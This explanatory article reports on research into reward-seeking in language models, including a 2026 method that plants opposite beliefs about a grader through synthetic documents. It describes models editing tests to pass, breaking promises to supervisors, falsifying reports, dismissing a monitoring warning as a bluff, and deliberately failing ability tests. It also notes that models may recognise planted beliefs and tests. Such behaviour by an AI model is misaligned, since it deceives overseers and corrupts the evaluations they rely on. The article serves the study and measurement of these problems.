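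In Turner's picture, a learner resembles Thorndike's cat, which became more inclined to claw the loop without coming to expect food. This fits the policy-gradient rule well, but it fits less well with learners such as Q-learners, which predict their future reward and choose the action with the highest prediction. The writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

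Developers train language models mostly with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, so on this point Turner's argument applies to them. Pretraining is a bigger problem for the argument. A robot that begins with no knowledge can't think about its reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about graders, test scores and reinforcement learning. If it considers what a grader would want and then does well, training can strengthen that line of thought along with the rest. Turner later acknowledged that he had not appreciated this in 2022 and said he now considered reward-seeking more likely. He still doubted that ordinary training would produce a model that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

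The two positions are closer than they appear, because Cotra describes which policy scores highest, while Turner describes which habits a training update can strengthen. A model will come to pursue high grades if it starts out thinking about graders at least occasionally and those thoughts help it score well. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

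When the grade and the developers' wishes agree, a model that follows the grade behaves exactly like one that follows the wishes. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what it does.

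The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a capable model may suspect a trap. In other examples, models realized they were being tested and sided with the user because they thought the real grader would reward that.

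The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further to predict the text of thousands of false documents, much as in pretraining. A language model wrote these documents, which included news articles, company memos and academic papers, all set in a world where the grader had a particular preference. They described what the grader liked but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour.

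A single belief would still be ambiguous. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. If a model learns that graders prefer comprehensions and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this happen in early trials. They solved the problem by setting the grader against a rival. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

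grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the rival prefers them

For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader's and the users' preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

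The researchers repeated this with two other style features, the use of single or double quotation marks and the handling of errors. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The researchers also set the rivals against one another, which brought the total to six pairings. Each pairing covered three features in two directions, so every version of a model required 36 separately trained copies.

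Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They had trained the copies to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, so they knew the right answer for each. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, and the original gpt-oss-120b did already favour the grader.

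A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, and Redwood had already reported that Kimi developed a weaker tendency to cheat. The false documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

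The main experiment used four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in its reinforcement learning. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew as training went on. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The gaps changed comparatively little when the researchers set users, the leadership and the European law against one another, so the later versions had not just become more obedient to whatever they read.

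The researchers also tested honesty, since programming style is harmless. In one exercise, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it can't finish the job without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

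| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finished tasks | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the late version's results, because it would have led the model to break its promise under both beliefs. Loyalty to OpenAI's leadership can't explain them either, since the model broke its promise most often when it believed the leadership wanted honesty. A second exercise, in which the model could falsify figures in an official report, showed the same pattern.

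The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any false documents. Learning that graders reward finished tasks therefore changed its behaviour little, while learning that they reward honesty made it much more honest. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they made honesty more salient.

### What the test leaves open

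None of the four versions of o3 had received safety training, and none was the model that OpenAI released. The results therefore show what reinforcement aimed at ability can do by itself in one training run, not how the released o3 behaves. But the lack of safety training can't fully explain reward-seeking, since the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI did release, also tended to favour the grader.

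The method also has limits. Training on false documents might change a model in unintended ways, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and altered models broadly on unrelated tasks. They had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed. The tasks were mostly short. More capable models may also recognise that a belief was planted.

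A larger dispute is over why the model follows the grader. It might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both. The difference matters because a model that seeks approval as a means has no reason to keep behaving well once the grader loses its power over it.

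*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, an online post about earlier experiments with o3, led to a debate on this point. The experiments gave the model an instruction and hinted that disobeying it would earn a reward. The late version followed the hint more often than either the early version or the released o3. It sometimes did so even after a warning that a person would read its reasoning, and in some of these cases it decided the warning was a bluff. It ignored the hint when the reward number had a name such as "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't acting on just any hint it saw.

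One participant argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would probably not take such obvious bait, because that would expose it. On this view, the late version cared about little beyond the immediate reward. The reply was that the model had not yet been through any safety training, so it had little reason to think that getting caught would have bad consequences for it. A model with a hidden aim might also have learned to go for the reward out of habit, without thinking about the aim each time. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

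Turner's objection also still partly holds. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle what it pursues, because a model that writes about getting a high reward may only mean doing the task well. The test with opposite beliefs improves on this by changing the model's belief and observing its behaviour. But in the promise exercise, the model had to finish a task to satisfy a grader that rewarded finished tasks. It never had to choose between getting a reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting a reward, which is the choice Turner considers decisive.

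The growth of reward-seeking doesn't seem to require a history of successful cheating. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI reported that successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the part of o3's training that it studied, while the model wrote more and more about how graders and overseers might judge it. In safety tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not trained on any tests of that kind. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A model must be aware of a grader before it can develop a wish to please it, but such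 awareness doesn't show that the wish exists.

Safety training had mixed effects on o3. The next table compares the late version with the released model on three of Apollo's tests. "Thoughts about graders" means written reasoning about how somebody might score or monitor the model.

| Test | Thoughts about graders, before and after (%) | Misconduct, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
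| Deliberately failing a test of ability | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible task | 62.1 → 58.3 | – |

On the log test, the released model almost never misbehaved or wrote about graders. Safety training may have replaced an interest in the grade with an interest in honesty, but the same results would also appear if the model had learned that graders reward honesty in such tests and had stopped writing this down. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations.
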